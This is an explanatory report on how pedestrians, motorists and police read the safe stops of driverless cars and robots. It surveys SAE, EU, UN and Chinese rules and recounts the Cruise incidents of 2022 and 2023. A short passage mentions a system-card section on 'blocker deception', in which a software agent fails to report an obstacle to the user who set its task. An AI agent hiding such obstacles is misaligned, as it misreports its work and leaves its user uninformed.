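# How bystanders read the safe stops of driverless vehicles and robots

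## What a safe stop is and what bystanders need to know about it

Engineers design driverless vehicles and mobile robots to stop when they cannot continue. The stop is meant to protect people on board and nearby, but it often leaves the machine standing in a street. Pedestrians, other motorists, police officers and firefighters then have to work out what has happened and what will happen next, with much less information than they would have if a driver were in the vehicle.

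A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused many such stops at once. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, as Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) described cars from Waymo's driverless taxi service standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, some of them mid-ride.

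A motorist behind one of these cars, stopped in a traffic lane with nobody inside, sees flashing lights and an empty driver's seat. The motorist cannot tell whether the car is waiting for the junction to clear or has lost a sensor, or whether it will set off in two seconds or stay until a truck removes it. Waymo explained the stops three days later, in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, a junction where everyone halts and then takes turns, but they can also "request a confirmation check" from the company before crossing. During the blackout, Waymo received more requests than it could handle, which bystanders could not have guessed from watching the cars.

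### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers usually call J3016. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. Some systems can do this only under certain conditions, such as in one city or on one type of road. Fallback is what happens when the system fails or leaves those conditions. On SAE International's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5, a Level 3 system may hand the driving back to a person in the car. At Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to manage the fallback alone, which is necessary when nobody is in the car.

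The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. In the scope that BSI, the British standards body, published for a standard on the subject, the manoeuvre lasts from the moment the system starts it until the vehicle reaches the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) sets out a dispute over whether "minimal risk condition" covers whatever stop a damaged system can still manage or only the stop that one should expect in that place. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the UN adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. Those rules use the name "mitigated risk condition".

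A minimal risk condition does not always look the same. In one of SAE International's examples, a car turns on its hazard flashers, drives to the shoulder, parks and summons help. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) compares two other cases. A motorway car with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and slow gently to a halt, while a low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might stop where it is. Both vehicles would be doing what their designers intended, but a passer-by could easily think that the shuttle had broken down and that the car's driver had pulled over to make a phone call.

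A safe stop is any stop that a machine makes because it cannot or should not continue. A pause is a halt while the system waits for an answer or a clear path, after which the vehicle may move without warning, so it is not a safe stop in the full sense. Some pauses are for remote assistance, which is advice or confirmation that a person elsewhere sends to the vehicle without driving it. Waymo's confirmation check is a form of remote assistance, and the San Francisco cars paused at dark signals to wait for it. As the blackout went on, they made safe stops when Waymo directed them to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves.

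### Bystanders and the missing driver

A bystander is anyone the machine affects who neither operates it nor rides in it, such as a pedestrian stepping around a delivery robot or a motorist stuck behind a driverless taxi. First responders (the police, fire and ambulance staff at an incident) are also bystanders, but unlike the others they may have a duty to get the machine out of the way. Passengers are not bystanders, although they may know no more than the people in the street. SAE International counts a vehicle as driverless even with people aboard, as long as none of them is driving or ready to take over, so a passenger whom an officer finds in the back seat is not in charge of it.

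SAE International divides the driving task into six parts. Five cover steering, speed, watching the road, responding to what is there and planning manoeuvres. The sixth is making the vehicle noticeable by "lighting, sounding the horn, signaling, gesturing". By this definition, a system that performs the whole task also takes over the driver's gestures. A car has lamps and a horn, but it has no face or hands to gesture with.

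The six parts cover only driving, so they leave out the other things a driver does at the roadside. A driver whose car has died makes eye contact with the motorist behind and waves him past. She gets out, opens the bonnet, tells the police officer that the battery has gone, and releases the handbrake so that three strangers can push. Most importantly, people can ask her questions. SAE International assigns part of this work to the people who run the fleet. Its list of functions they may perform includes acting as the responsible agent towards law enforcement, emergency responders and other authorities. The list includes no similar role towards pedestrians or the motorist behind, though SAE International does not present it as complete.

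### Four questions

A bystander in front of a halted machine needs answers to four questions:

1. Has it stopped on purpose or broken down?
2. Will it move again without warning?
3. May I pass, approach or touch it?
4. Who can move it, and how do I reach them?

A vehicle's stop is often both deliberate and the result of a breakdown. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition. In a worse case, the automated driving system is too badly damaged to perform any fallback, and a separate function of the vehicle brings it to a controlled stop in its path. A vehicle may also pause when nothing is wrong. Any of these can leave a car standing in a lane. Robots can be similarly ambiguous even before they stop. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human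 Interaction* that a robot's hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure. In practice, bystanders want to know whether a working system still controls the machine.

Hazard lights warn people to take care, but they don't show whether a driverless vehicle has finished a safe stop or why it stopped. SAE International's example car switches them on before it pulls over, while BSI's does so as part of coming to rest. A proposed guidance text for the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, includes them as an option for a stopped vehicle. Human drivers use them both for a flat tyre and for a quick delivery.

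Of the four questions, the most dangerous to get wrong is whether the machine will move again. People are used to ordinary cars, which stay put when nobody is at the wheel, but an empty driver's seat doesn't show whether a driverless car will move. Under the proposed UN guidance, a vehicle in a mitigated risk condition would be fully stopped with its parking brake on, unlike one that has only paused, but bystanders can't see a parking brake from the pavement. SAE International's definition uses the word "stable" but doesn't specify for how long.

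People near a stopped machine need to know whether they can safely pass, approach or touch it, and the question differs from person to person. The motorist behind wants to pass, a pedestrian wants to cross in front of the bumper, and a firefighter may need to put a hand on the door or run a hose under the chassis. Much of the answer depends on whether the machine will move, but a vehicle that stays put may still have damaged electrics. People can come into closer contact with robots. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that ambiguous modes and poorly communicated hazards may encourage people to put their hands in the wrong place or enter the robot's workspace at the wrong time. Too much caution can also do harm, because a crew that keeps its distance from a vehicle that is safely shut down loses minutes it may need.

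In an ordinary breakdown, the driver can move the car, or failing that a tow truck can. A driverless car might need a technician to travel to the scene, or it might move itself once it gets the confirmation it is waiting for. A bystander who reaches a remote assistant has not reached someone who can move the car, because the assistant advises the car but does not drive it. In San Francisco, Waymo could not handle all the requests from its own cars, so a bystander who knew whom to call might still have waited a long time.

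### Legibility and predictability

In robotics research, legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer a machine's goal or state from what it does and shows. Predictability is how closely the machine's behaviour matches what the observer already expects. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) modelled both qualities mathematically and distinguished them by the direction of the observer's reasoning. An observer who knows the robot's goal and anticipates its motion relies on predictability, while one who watches the motion and infers the goal relies on legibility. The paper's experiments supported the model's prediction that the two can conflict. A robot that exaggerates a movement may reveal its goal sooner because the movement differs from what people expected.

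The distinction between predictable and legible behaviour also applies to stops. A car that halts at a dark traffic light is very predictable, since every careful driver halts there, but it is hardly legible, because the same halt fits a car taking its turn, a car waiting for a remote employee and a car that has failed. Few passers-by would expect a delivery robot to back away from a crossing, park against a wall and fold down its flag, yet most might understand within seconds that it had stopped work for the day. A designer who aims only for predictability could therefore produce many stops that bystanders cannot interpret.

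A stopped machine is also harder to read than the moving ones for which researchers first developed the idea of legibility. Once a vehicle has stopped, an observer has only how it came to a halt, where it stands, and any lights, text or sound it gives out. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that robots should make themselves understandable mainly through motion, with signals as a complement, and that their fallback behaviour outside the conditions for which engineers have validated them should be "simple and recognizable". They offer this as a principle that still needs validation. If they are right, much of a stop's legibility depends on the seconds before it, which a motorist who comes round the corner a minute later has missed.

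### Misread stops and obstructive stops

Bystanders can misread a vehicle's stop, and the stopped vehicle can also be in the way. Accounts of driverless vehicles often don't distinguish between these problems. Fortune described Waymo cars that had stopped in the middle of an intersection while other cars swerved around them. The other drivers presumably understood that the Waymos weren't moving, but the intersection was still obstructed. A car stopped at the kerb blocks nobody, but it can still hit a pedestrian who thinks it is shut down and steps in front of it as it pulls away.

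The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A clearer lamp may help the pedestrian at the kerb, but it won't help an ambulance stuck behind a car that everyone already knows is stuck. The ambulance could get through sooner if the car stopped somewhere else or less often, or if an operator could move it quickly. Waymo's response to the blackout was largely aimed at this second problem. It announced a software update that would let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to update its training for first responders, which could help them understand a stop as well as clear one.

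Incident reports seldom cleanly separate stops that block the road from stops that people misread. The headline on Mijares Torres's article says that the cars "froze" and "blocked traffic". The first phrase describes how a stop looks and the second describes its effect on the road, but neither shows whether anybody misjudged what a car would do next. Even a large count of blocked streets is therefore poor evidence about misreading. The two problems are connected in practice, though, because a car in the way forces people to act on some reading of it, by driving round it or knocking on the window. A wrong reading then has worse consequences than it would beside a parked car.

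### Vehicles, robots and software agents

Nearly all the evidence about bystanders concerns vehicles and robots. The clearest vehicle cases are those with no driver at all, but cars that rely on a person to take over can stop in a similar way. SAE International describes Level 3 cars that stop in their path when that person does not respond, so a bystander who finds one may be looking at a medical emergency.

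When something blocks a software agent, a program that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, someone similarly has to find out that the work has stopped and why. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document for two new models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". If an agent doesn't report an obstacle, it leaves the user who set the task uninformed, rather than a bystander.

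## What standards and laws require of a safe stop

Designers of driverless vehicles follow technical standards and vehicle regulations, so these documents are good evidence of what a stopped vehicle has to show the people around it. Most of their provisions on stopping concern where the vehicle stops and how hard it brakes, which affects whether it ends up in the way. Only a few concern signals to people outside, and nearly all of those are about hazard lights.

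The documents differ in legal force. SAE International's J3016 is a recommended practice, so no company breaks a law by departing from it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) binds every EU member state and sets conditions for type approval, the official certificate that a vehicle design meets the rules. The UN's rules of June 2026 and China's mandatory standard of July 2026 are newer and not yet in full effect.

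### A definition without a floor

The April 2021 edition of J3016 defines the minimal risk condition by its purpose of reducing the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Levels 4 and 5, the form of this condition varies with the type and extent of the failure, the conditions the system is designed for, and the circumstances at the time. The definition does not prescribe a stopping place or a signal.

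ISO 23793-1, a 2024 international standard, sorts safe stops into types. In a straight stop, the vehicle brakes without steering to follow the road. In an in-lane stop, it keeps to its lane while it slows, and in a shoulder stop, it leaves the traffic lanes. A shoulder stop requires far more of the sensors and steering to be working than a straight stop does, so an engineer who knows the type can guess how much of the system still worked. A bystander usually can't make that guess. On a straight road, a straight stop and an in-lane stop leave the car in the same place. On a bend, a straight stop could leave the car across a lane line, which many people would take for a crash.

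The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing in 2022 for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, objected that J3016 sets no minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. A Level 4 system, unlike a Level 3 one, must reach that condition without a person's help. If the condition is whatever state a system can reach given its limitations, then a system that can only brake in its lane qualifies as Level 4, because it reaches its minimal risk condition every time it brakes. But a car that stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond has long been the standard example of Level 3, so this reading would leave no Level 3 systems.

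As a remedy, Smith split the term in two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle can reach given the constraints of its automated driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given only the constraints of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. A Level 4 system that cannot reach the expected condition has failed, even if it reaches the attainable one.

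He applied the distinction to three Level 4 cars, each of which stops in a traffic lane, turns on its emergency flashers and calls for help. The first breaks its driveshaft in heavy traffic and physically cannot reach the shoulder. The second is on a narrow road that a blizzard has made impassable, even for a human driver. For these two, stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition, because a perfect system could have done no better. The third loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. It can still roll and steer, but its system can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can attain, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the automated driving system has failed.

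Smith did not think such a failure necessarily deserved condemnation. A human driver blinded in the same collision might also stop in the lane, but automated systems, unlike people, are designed to cope with lost hardware.

Under the proposal, the minimum standard is that a vehicle that cannot continue should stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or a part of the vehicle other than the automated driving system prevents it. A manufacturer could not lower this standard by building a poorer system. If a system without adequate backup power loses its main supply, the car may be unable to leave the traffic lanes, but the standard still calls for it to do so. Smith conceded that the line between the automated driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, which applies the brakes, could belong to either, and in a vehicle built for automation from the start,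 the parts may be too closely integrated to separate.

To the motorist behind, the three cars look the same. Smith's distinction helps regulators and courts assign responsibility for a stop, but it doesn't change what people in the street see. A minimum standard might still make stops easier to read indirectly. If systems reached the shoulder whenever the road and the machinery allowed it, a car standing in a lane would be rarer and a stronger sign that something serious had gone wrong. As long as systems differ widely in what they can do, a stopped car's position is weak evidence about its condition.

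### Where the vehicle must stop

The European Commission's regulation covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park with automated parking. The EU has amended it since 2022, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, so some of the original wording described below may have changed.

Under point 5.1 of Annex II, the system must bring the vehicle to a standstill during a minimal risk manoeuvre and aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It may brake harder after a severe failure. A vehicle braking steadily at the 4 metres per second squared limit stops from 50 km/h in about three and a half seconds and 24 metres, and from 30 km/h in about two seconds and nine metres. A gentler stop takes longer, but in town the manoeuvre can easily be over before a pedestrian notices it.

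The regulation requires the vehicle to stop "in the safest possible place", taking account of the surrounding traffic and the road infrastructure. Both lie outside the automated driving system, so the rule is close to Smith's expected condition. But the regulation does not list acceptable places or rule out a traffic lane, and a manufacturer could argue that the safest possible place for a car with failed sensors was the lane it was already in. The regulation lists a separate duty to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic under its requirements for normal driving, not those for the stop.

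The UN adopted two regulations in June 2026 under separate treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also accommodates countries with other certification systems, such as the United States. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force after about a month, but the treaty procedure for Regulation No. 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so the outcome is open until the end of January 2027.

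Drafters of the global regulation were still replacing the old vocabulary late in the process. One proposal changed "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to *ADS*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The new term describes a car stranded in a live lane more accurately, because "mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been, while "minimal" suggests that no safer state was available.

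The new rules establish when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state should be, according to the proposed guidance text that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The possible end states include a stop in the lane, a stop on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. The process may vary with the situation and the system's capabilities. Smith had criticised J3016 for the same dependence on capabilities, and the UN text gives a weak system the same freedom.

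The experts who drafted the guidance were unsure about this passage. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, a paper of 30 April 2026 recommended leaving the explanation out because the group had not fully explored how fallback would differ between driving features that rely on a person in the car who can take over and those that do not. A later proposal restored the text with one paragraph removed. SAE International wanted the guidance to correct the idea that features without such a person could meet a lower standard. Under its proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both types would have to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for.

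The UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) adopted the whole guidance document in September 2026. The date comes from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that cites the UN documents. Its compiler used language models and warns that the guide is not authoritative. A revised version of the guidance document went to the UN's vehicle-standards forum in November, and the plan is for the forum to adopt a final version at its 201st session, after another review in January 2027. The document interprets the rules and adds no requirements. Published summaries of the later versions list only broad subjects, so the passage on end states is best treated as a proposal.

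The draft of Regulation No. 185 also contained a rule against unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under the guidance that the United Kingdom proposed for this rule, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a vehicle may join from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though other road users must adapt their speed. These examples concern vehicles in the flow of traffic, and none resembles a car that has made a safe stop in the middle of a lane. Manufacturers and approval authorities will probably have to decide case by case whether a safe stop can itself be an unreasonable disruption.

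China's GB 44721-2026 comes closest to setting a minimum requirement. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a Level 3 system whose driver fails to take over must be able to change lanes, and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside stop unsafe. A Level 4 system must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that the February 2026 draft would require a car to pull over if its driver did not respond.

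The standard thus requires of Level 3 cars much of what Smith thought only a Level 4 developer promises. But its exception for severe failures seems wider than his, since it does not distinguish a broken driveshaft from broken sensors, and the car that hit the deer could probably still stop in its lane. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) describes the standard as a legally binding minimum for market access, whereas its 2024 predecessor was only a recommendation. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

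### What the vehicle must show

A better stopping place reduces obstruction, but bystanders can still misread a well-parked car. BSI's definition of the minimal risk condition gives examples of reasons for a stop: mechanical breakdown, failure of the automated driving system, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and an unresponsive human driver. Bystanders first want to know whether a working system still controls the machine, and the answer is not the same in all these cases. A useful rule on signals would therefore have to distinguish between them.

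The EU regulation requires a signal to other road users at several moments. Under point 4.1.2.3 of Annex II, the system must signal a major failure and the "resulting operational status" as soon as it detects them. Under point 5.2, it must signal its intention to place the vehicle in a minimal risk condition. Both points mention hazard lights only as an example. Point 2.1.4, on critical situations, requires the system to activate the hazard lights automatically. All three points refer to "traffic rules", so the signal a vehicle gives depends on national traffic law, which legislators mostly wrote for cars with drivers.

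A motorist who sees the flashers cannot tell which of these provisions triggered them. The car may be about to stop, it may have a major failure and still be rolling, or it may have been standing there for an hour. Human drivers use the same lamps for their own reasons, which adds to the doubt. Bystanders most want to know the car's "operational status" in the literal sense, but two lamps blinking in unison cannot convey it.

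A driverless vehicle often records why it stopped. A European Commission regulation requires the automated driving system to record the start of every minimal risk manoeuvre and the arrival at a minimal risk condition, with the position, the time to within a second and, as appropriate, the reason. An investigator with the right equipment can read this record later through a standard socket. The regulation does not require the vehicle to display any of this information on its exterior.

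The regulation covers pauses even less thoroughly. It allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary, much as Waymo's staff do. A vehicle waiting for confirmation may not have begun a minimal risk manoeuvre, and point 5.2 applies only to a vehicle that has. National traffic rules may still require hazard lights if the waiting vehicle is in a lane, but the regulation does not require it to look different from a vehicle that has stopped for good.

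The UN's preference for existing lamps dates from 2022. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV recommendations on AV external signalling*, GRVA advised against requiring lamps beyond those on ordinary vehicles. It thought the existing lamps might be suitable for signalling the start of a fallback, where the law permits. It let each country decide whether to have marker lamps, and the carmakers' international association objected to leaving that choice to individual countries. The UN forum endorsed the recommendations that November.

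The UN guidance proposed in 2026 is looser than the EU's wording, because it lists hazard lights only as something an end state "could include". China's standard requires Level 3 and Level 4 systems to switch them on. A car that stopped without any lights would break the Chinese rule but could be consistent with the proposed guidance, unless local traffic law demanded more.

The UN rules also make it unlikely that safe stops will look alike. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, monitoring after sale and safety cases than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a manufacturer's structured, evidence-backed argument that its vehicle is safe enough. This approach suits a technology that is changing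 quickly, but two manufacturers could satisfy the same rule with stops that have little in common. People learn what a signal means mostly by encountering it repeatedly in the same form, as they did with reversing lights.

### When the vehicle may move again

Under point 5.3 of the EU regulation, a stopped vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause of the manoeuvre is no longer present. The system's self-checks alone can be enough to confirm this, or the confirmation can come from an operator on board or a remote operator. After a crash, the system may not resume normal operation until similar checks have confirmed that the vehicle is safe to operate. These conditions protect people from a faulty vehicle that starts moving, but they do not help a pedestrian foresee when a repaired or recovered vehicle is about to move.

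Point 2.1.4 comes closest to requiring a warning. If the vehicle drives off again automatically, the system must also switch off the hazard lights automatically. The regulation sets no minimum time between the lights going out and the vehicle moving, so both may happen at once. A pause of two or three seconds would give a usable warning, at least to people who had learned the sequence.

A vehicle may also move while the fault remains. Under the regulation's definitions, an operator, on board or remote, can request a low-speed manoeuvre after the minimal risk manoeuvre. The system then drives the vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, with whatever performance remains. Point 5.3 contains no express exception for this, but the definitions clearly cover it.

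This provision is sensible for the traffic behind, because the lane can be cleared without waiting for a tow truck. But it makes the stop harder for bystanders to read, because a car with flashing lights and an empty seat that appears to have finished its safe stop can start rolling at a brisk walking pace while someone is walking round the bumper.

China's standard sets the firmest rule, but only for Level 3 cars. Once a Level 3 system has brought a car to a minimal risk condition, nobody can reactivate the system until someone restarts the powertrain, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary. The system therefore cannot drive the car away, although the person inside may take the wheel. A bystander would benefit from the rule only if she knew it and recognised the car as Level 3. The summary does not extend the restart condition to Level 4 cars, which may have nobody inside.

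Several questions about what follows a stop are still open at the UN. A British paper of 22 September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the definition of the mitigated risk condition, the deactivation of the driving feature and the obligations that apply afterwards. Another British paper, from October, divides remote support into four categories: disabling a feature, monitoring a fleet, advising a vehicle and driving it remotely. It also suggests possible requirements for how a system should perform when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout.

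Any binding answers will take time. In November, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly sought authority to revise the two new instruments. The last draft amendments are due by January 2029.

### Approaching the vehicle and getting it moved

The EU regulation does not require stopped vehicles to show people outside whether they may pass, approach or touch them, and the published summaries of the UN and Chinese rules mention no such requirement. The EU regulation's communication provisions concern the people inside. If a remote operator is part of the safety concept, passengers must have a clearly marked audiovisual link to that person. Passengers must also be able to request a stop and, in an emergency, to get out of the stopped vehicle.

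The remote operator must have cameras that cover the vehicle's interior and surroundings, and must be able to open powered doors. The operator can therefore see a pedestrian hesitate in front of the vehicle, but the regulation provides no way for the pedestrian to call the operator.

Under the regulation, a manufacturer may provide manual driving at up to 6 km/h for maintenance or to take over after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The driver can sit in the vehicle or use a remote control from up to ten metres away, as long as the vehicle stays in their line of sight. The regulation does not require anyone to show bystanders who is controlling the vehicle, so passers-by could see an empty car move slowly without knowing that someone on the pavement is driving it.

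The manufacturer must also write an operating manual with instructions for operators, passengers and public authorities in case of failure. Dual-mode vehicles, which a person can also drive, must let police officers recognise which mode is active. Neither requirement covers motorists stuck behind a stopped vehicle. A manual would be of little use to them, but a telephone number on the rear window might help.

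Local rules sometimes do more to get a stranded vehicle moved. Shanghai's measures for trial and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require the operator to dispatch staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. They also require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, which the authorities may relax to one for every three. These are sensible rules about obstruction, but they also limit how long bystanders have to interpret the vehicle unaided, because someone they can question should eventually arrive.

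GB 44721-2026 requires extensive disclosure, but according to SESEC the information goes in owner's manuals, dashboards and websites, where the vehicle's users will find it. In the United States, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters, including ones on dealing with emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

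### Which stops a manufacturer must report

The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after sale and report certain events, and the choice of events affects what regulators can learn about safe stops. The draft required a report when a system needed to achieve a mitigated risk condition but failed. SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the draft required no report when a vehicle achieved the condition but stopped somewhere unsafe. The draft also did not define an unsafe stopping place, or require a report when the vehicle came into conflict with other road users on the way to the stop. SAE's paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), kept the four circumstances in which a manufacturer would have to report. Drafters kept amending the fallback requirements until June, so the final wording may differ.

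If the gap survived, it covers many of the stops that matter most to people outside the vehicle. A car that halts across the exit of a fire station, with its parking brake on and its lights flashing, has reached a mitigated risk condition. So has one that brakes so unexpectedly that a cyclist has to swerve round it. Either case might be reported under another heading if it led to a collision, but the obstruction or near miss alone would not count as a failure to reach the condition. A manufacturer could report no such failures even if its cars regularly blocked junctions and startled cyclists.

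## Incident records: vehicles that moved again after stopping

Manufacturers do not have to report every stop that confuses people or gets in the way, so the public record consists largely of bystanders' videos and investigations into serious injuries. Two San Francisco cases are unusually well documented. In both, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped, moved off and stopped again. In April 2022, the car looked as if it was fleeing the police when it moved off. In October 2023, the car dragged an injured woman along the road when it moved off.

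### The police stop of April 2022

San Francisco police pulled over a Cruise car at about 10 p.m. on 1 April 2022 because its headlights were off, according to the department's account in Mahoning Matters' *Driverless car is pulled over by cops, but then it drives away* (2022). *Watch a Cruise robotaxi get pulled over by SF police* (Crowe, 2022) describes a bystander's video of the stop, which opens with the car waiting at a red light and a police car behind it. When the light turns green, the car stays where it is, and an officer walks up and tries the driver's door, which is locked. "There's nobody in it," an officer says on the recording, according to Gitlin's *Driverless car appears to flee the scene*.

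As the officer walked back to his patrol car, the Cruise car drove off across the junction. Less than ten seconds later it pulled over and flashed its hazard lights. The police followed, and this time two officers inspected it, according to Fortune (2022).

The people watching found it funny and baffling. "Are you serious? How does that happen?" one of them asked (KIRO 7, 2022). According to Engadget's *An autonomous Cruise vehicle left police confused* (2022), the video went up on Instagram on 2 April but spread widely only a week later, when the technology publisher Seth Weintraub shared it with a joke about the car going on the run. Gitlin's headline described the car as appearing to flee, and Fortune's reporter wrote that it appeared to "make a run for it".

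Cruise replied on Twitter on 10 April that the car had yielded to the police vehicle and then pulled over at the nearest safe location, "as intended". An officer had contacted its staff, and the police issued no citation. The next day the company told Crowe that human error had left the headlights off, and that the car had yielded to the police car and stopped in its lane. Once it was clear that the police wanted this car, and the officer had moved away from it, "Cruise personnel directed the AV to pull over" on the far side of the junction.

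The two versions are compatible, but anyone who read only the tweet would have concluded that the car moved on its own, when somebody at Cruise had told it to go. This was the useful information for the officer in the road, because it meant he could have asked a person to keep the car still. Cruise had a dedicated telephone line for the police. Neither of Cruise's statements includes the time of the officer's call, so it is unclear whether he had any warning that the car would move.

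Cruise's explanation also shows why the car seemed to be fleeing. Waiting until the officer was clear of the vehicle is a sensible precaution against running over his foot, but a driver trying to escape would also leave when the officer turned his back. A human driver who wanted to park somewhere safer would have called out to the officer first or pointed across the junction. The car did neither, and Crowe mentions hazard lights only at the second stop.

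The car had therefore only paused at the traffic light, and its safe stop was the one across the junction. Bystanders could not easily tell that the first stop was a pause, because the car had stopped at a red light like any other car and then stayed put when the light changed. They might have thought that it had broken down, was obeying the police or had failed to detect the green light. Viewers could rule out a breakdown only after the car had been moving for a few seconds, and by then most had decided that it was fleeing.

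Driverless cars still sometimes move when police expect them to wait. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco while it cleared debris. A Waymo car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and then hesitated, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The officers closed the gap, and the car dropped back into the queue. A patrol car in the way stops a driverless vehicle whatever its software is doing, so the officers did not have to work out what the car would do next.

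### The crash of October 2023

The records of the second case are much more detailed. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators after the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for paid rides.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light on Market Street. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

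In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines from the Exponent and Quinn Emanuel reports. The timings below come from Exponent, except the time of the remote connection, which comes from Quinn Emanuel.

| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h (21.7 mph) |
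| 0.25 seconds before | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 30 km/h (18.6 mph) |
| 1.78 seconds after | The Cruise car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 seconds after | It moves off to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 seconds | Cruise's remote assistance staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 seconds after | The car's software detects abnormal wheel rotation and begins a stop |
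| 8.8 seconds after | The car comes to rest |

During the pull-over the car travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It stopped there only because the trapped woman's body had interfered with the rotation of its wheels. Otherwise, according to Quinn Emanuel, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) or one full block while its software looked for a place to pull over.

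The software had chosen the wrong response to the collision. Cruise explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, that a collision detection subsystem selects what the car does after an impact. In many cases the car pulls over out of traffic, and in others it stays where it is, depending on what it hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe the impact seems to be.

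The subsystem worked out the point of impact from the objects the car had tracked just before the collision. According to Exponent, the woman was lying so low and so close that the car's lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for a pull-over, instead of a frontal impact, which would have called for an emergency stop. Whether the software classified her as a person made no difference, because after a collision it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

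A mapping error also contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was meant to take it, but its digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane. The software therefore rejected the spot, and the car set off to find another.

Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system to update the software in the collision detection subsystem. According to the company, the car would have stayed still in the October collision if it had had the update. The update changed what the cars would do after such a crash but added no new signals for people outside.

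### What people at the scene could tell

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, too short for anyone watching to recognise it. Someone at the crossing would have seen a car brake hard, hit a woman and roll on a little before it halted. People who arrived later saw only a stationary car with a woman beneath it, so the obvious conclusion was that the car had stopped where it hit her.

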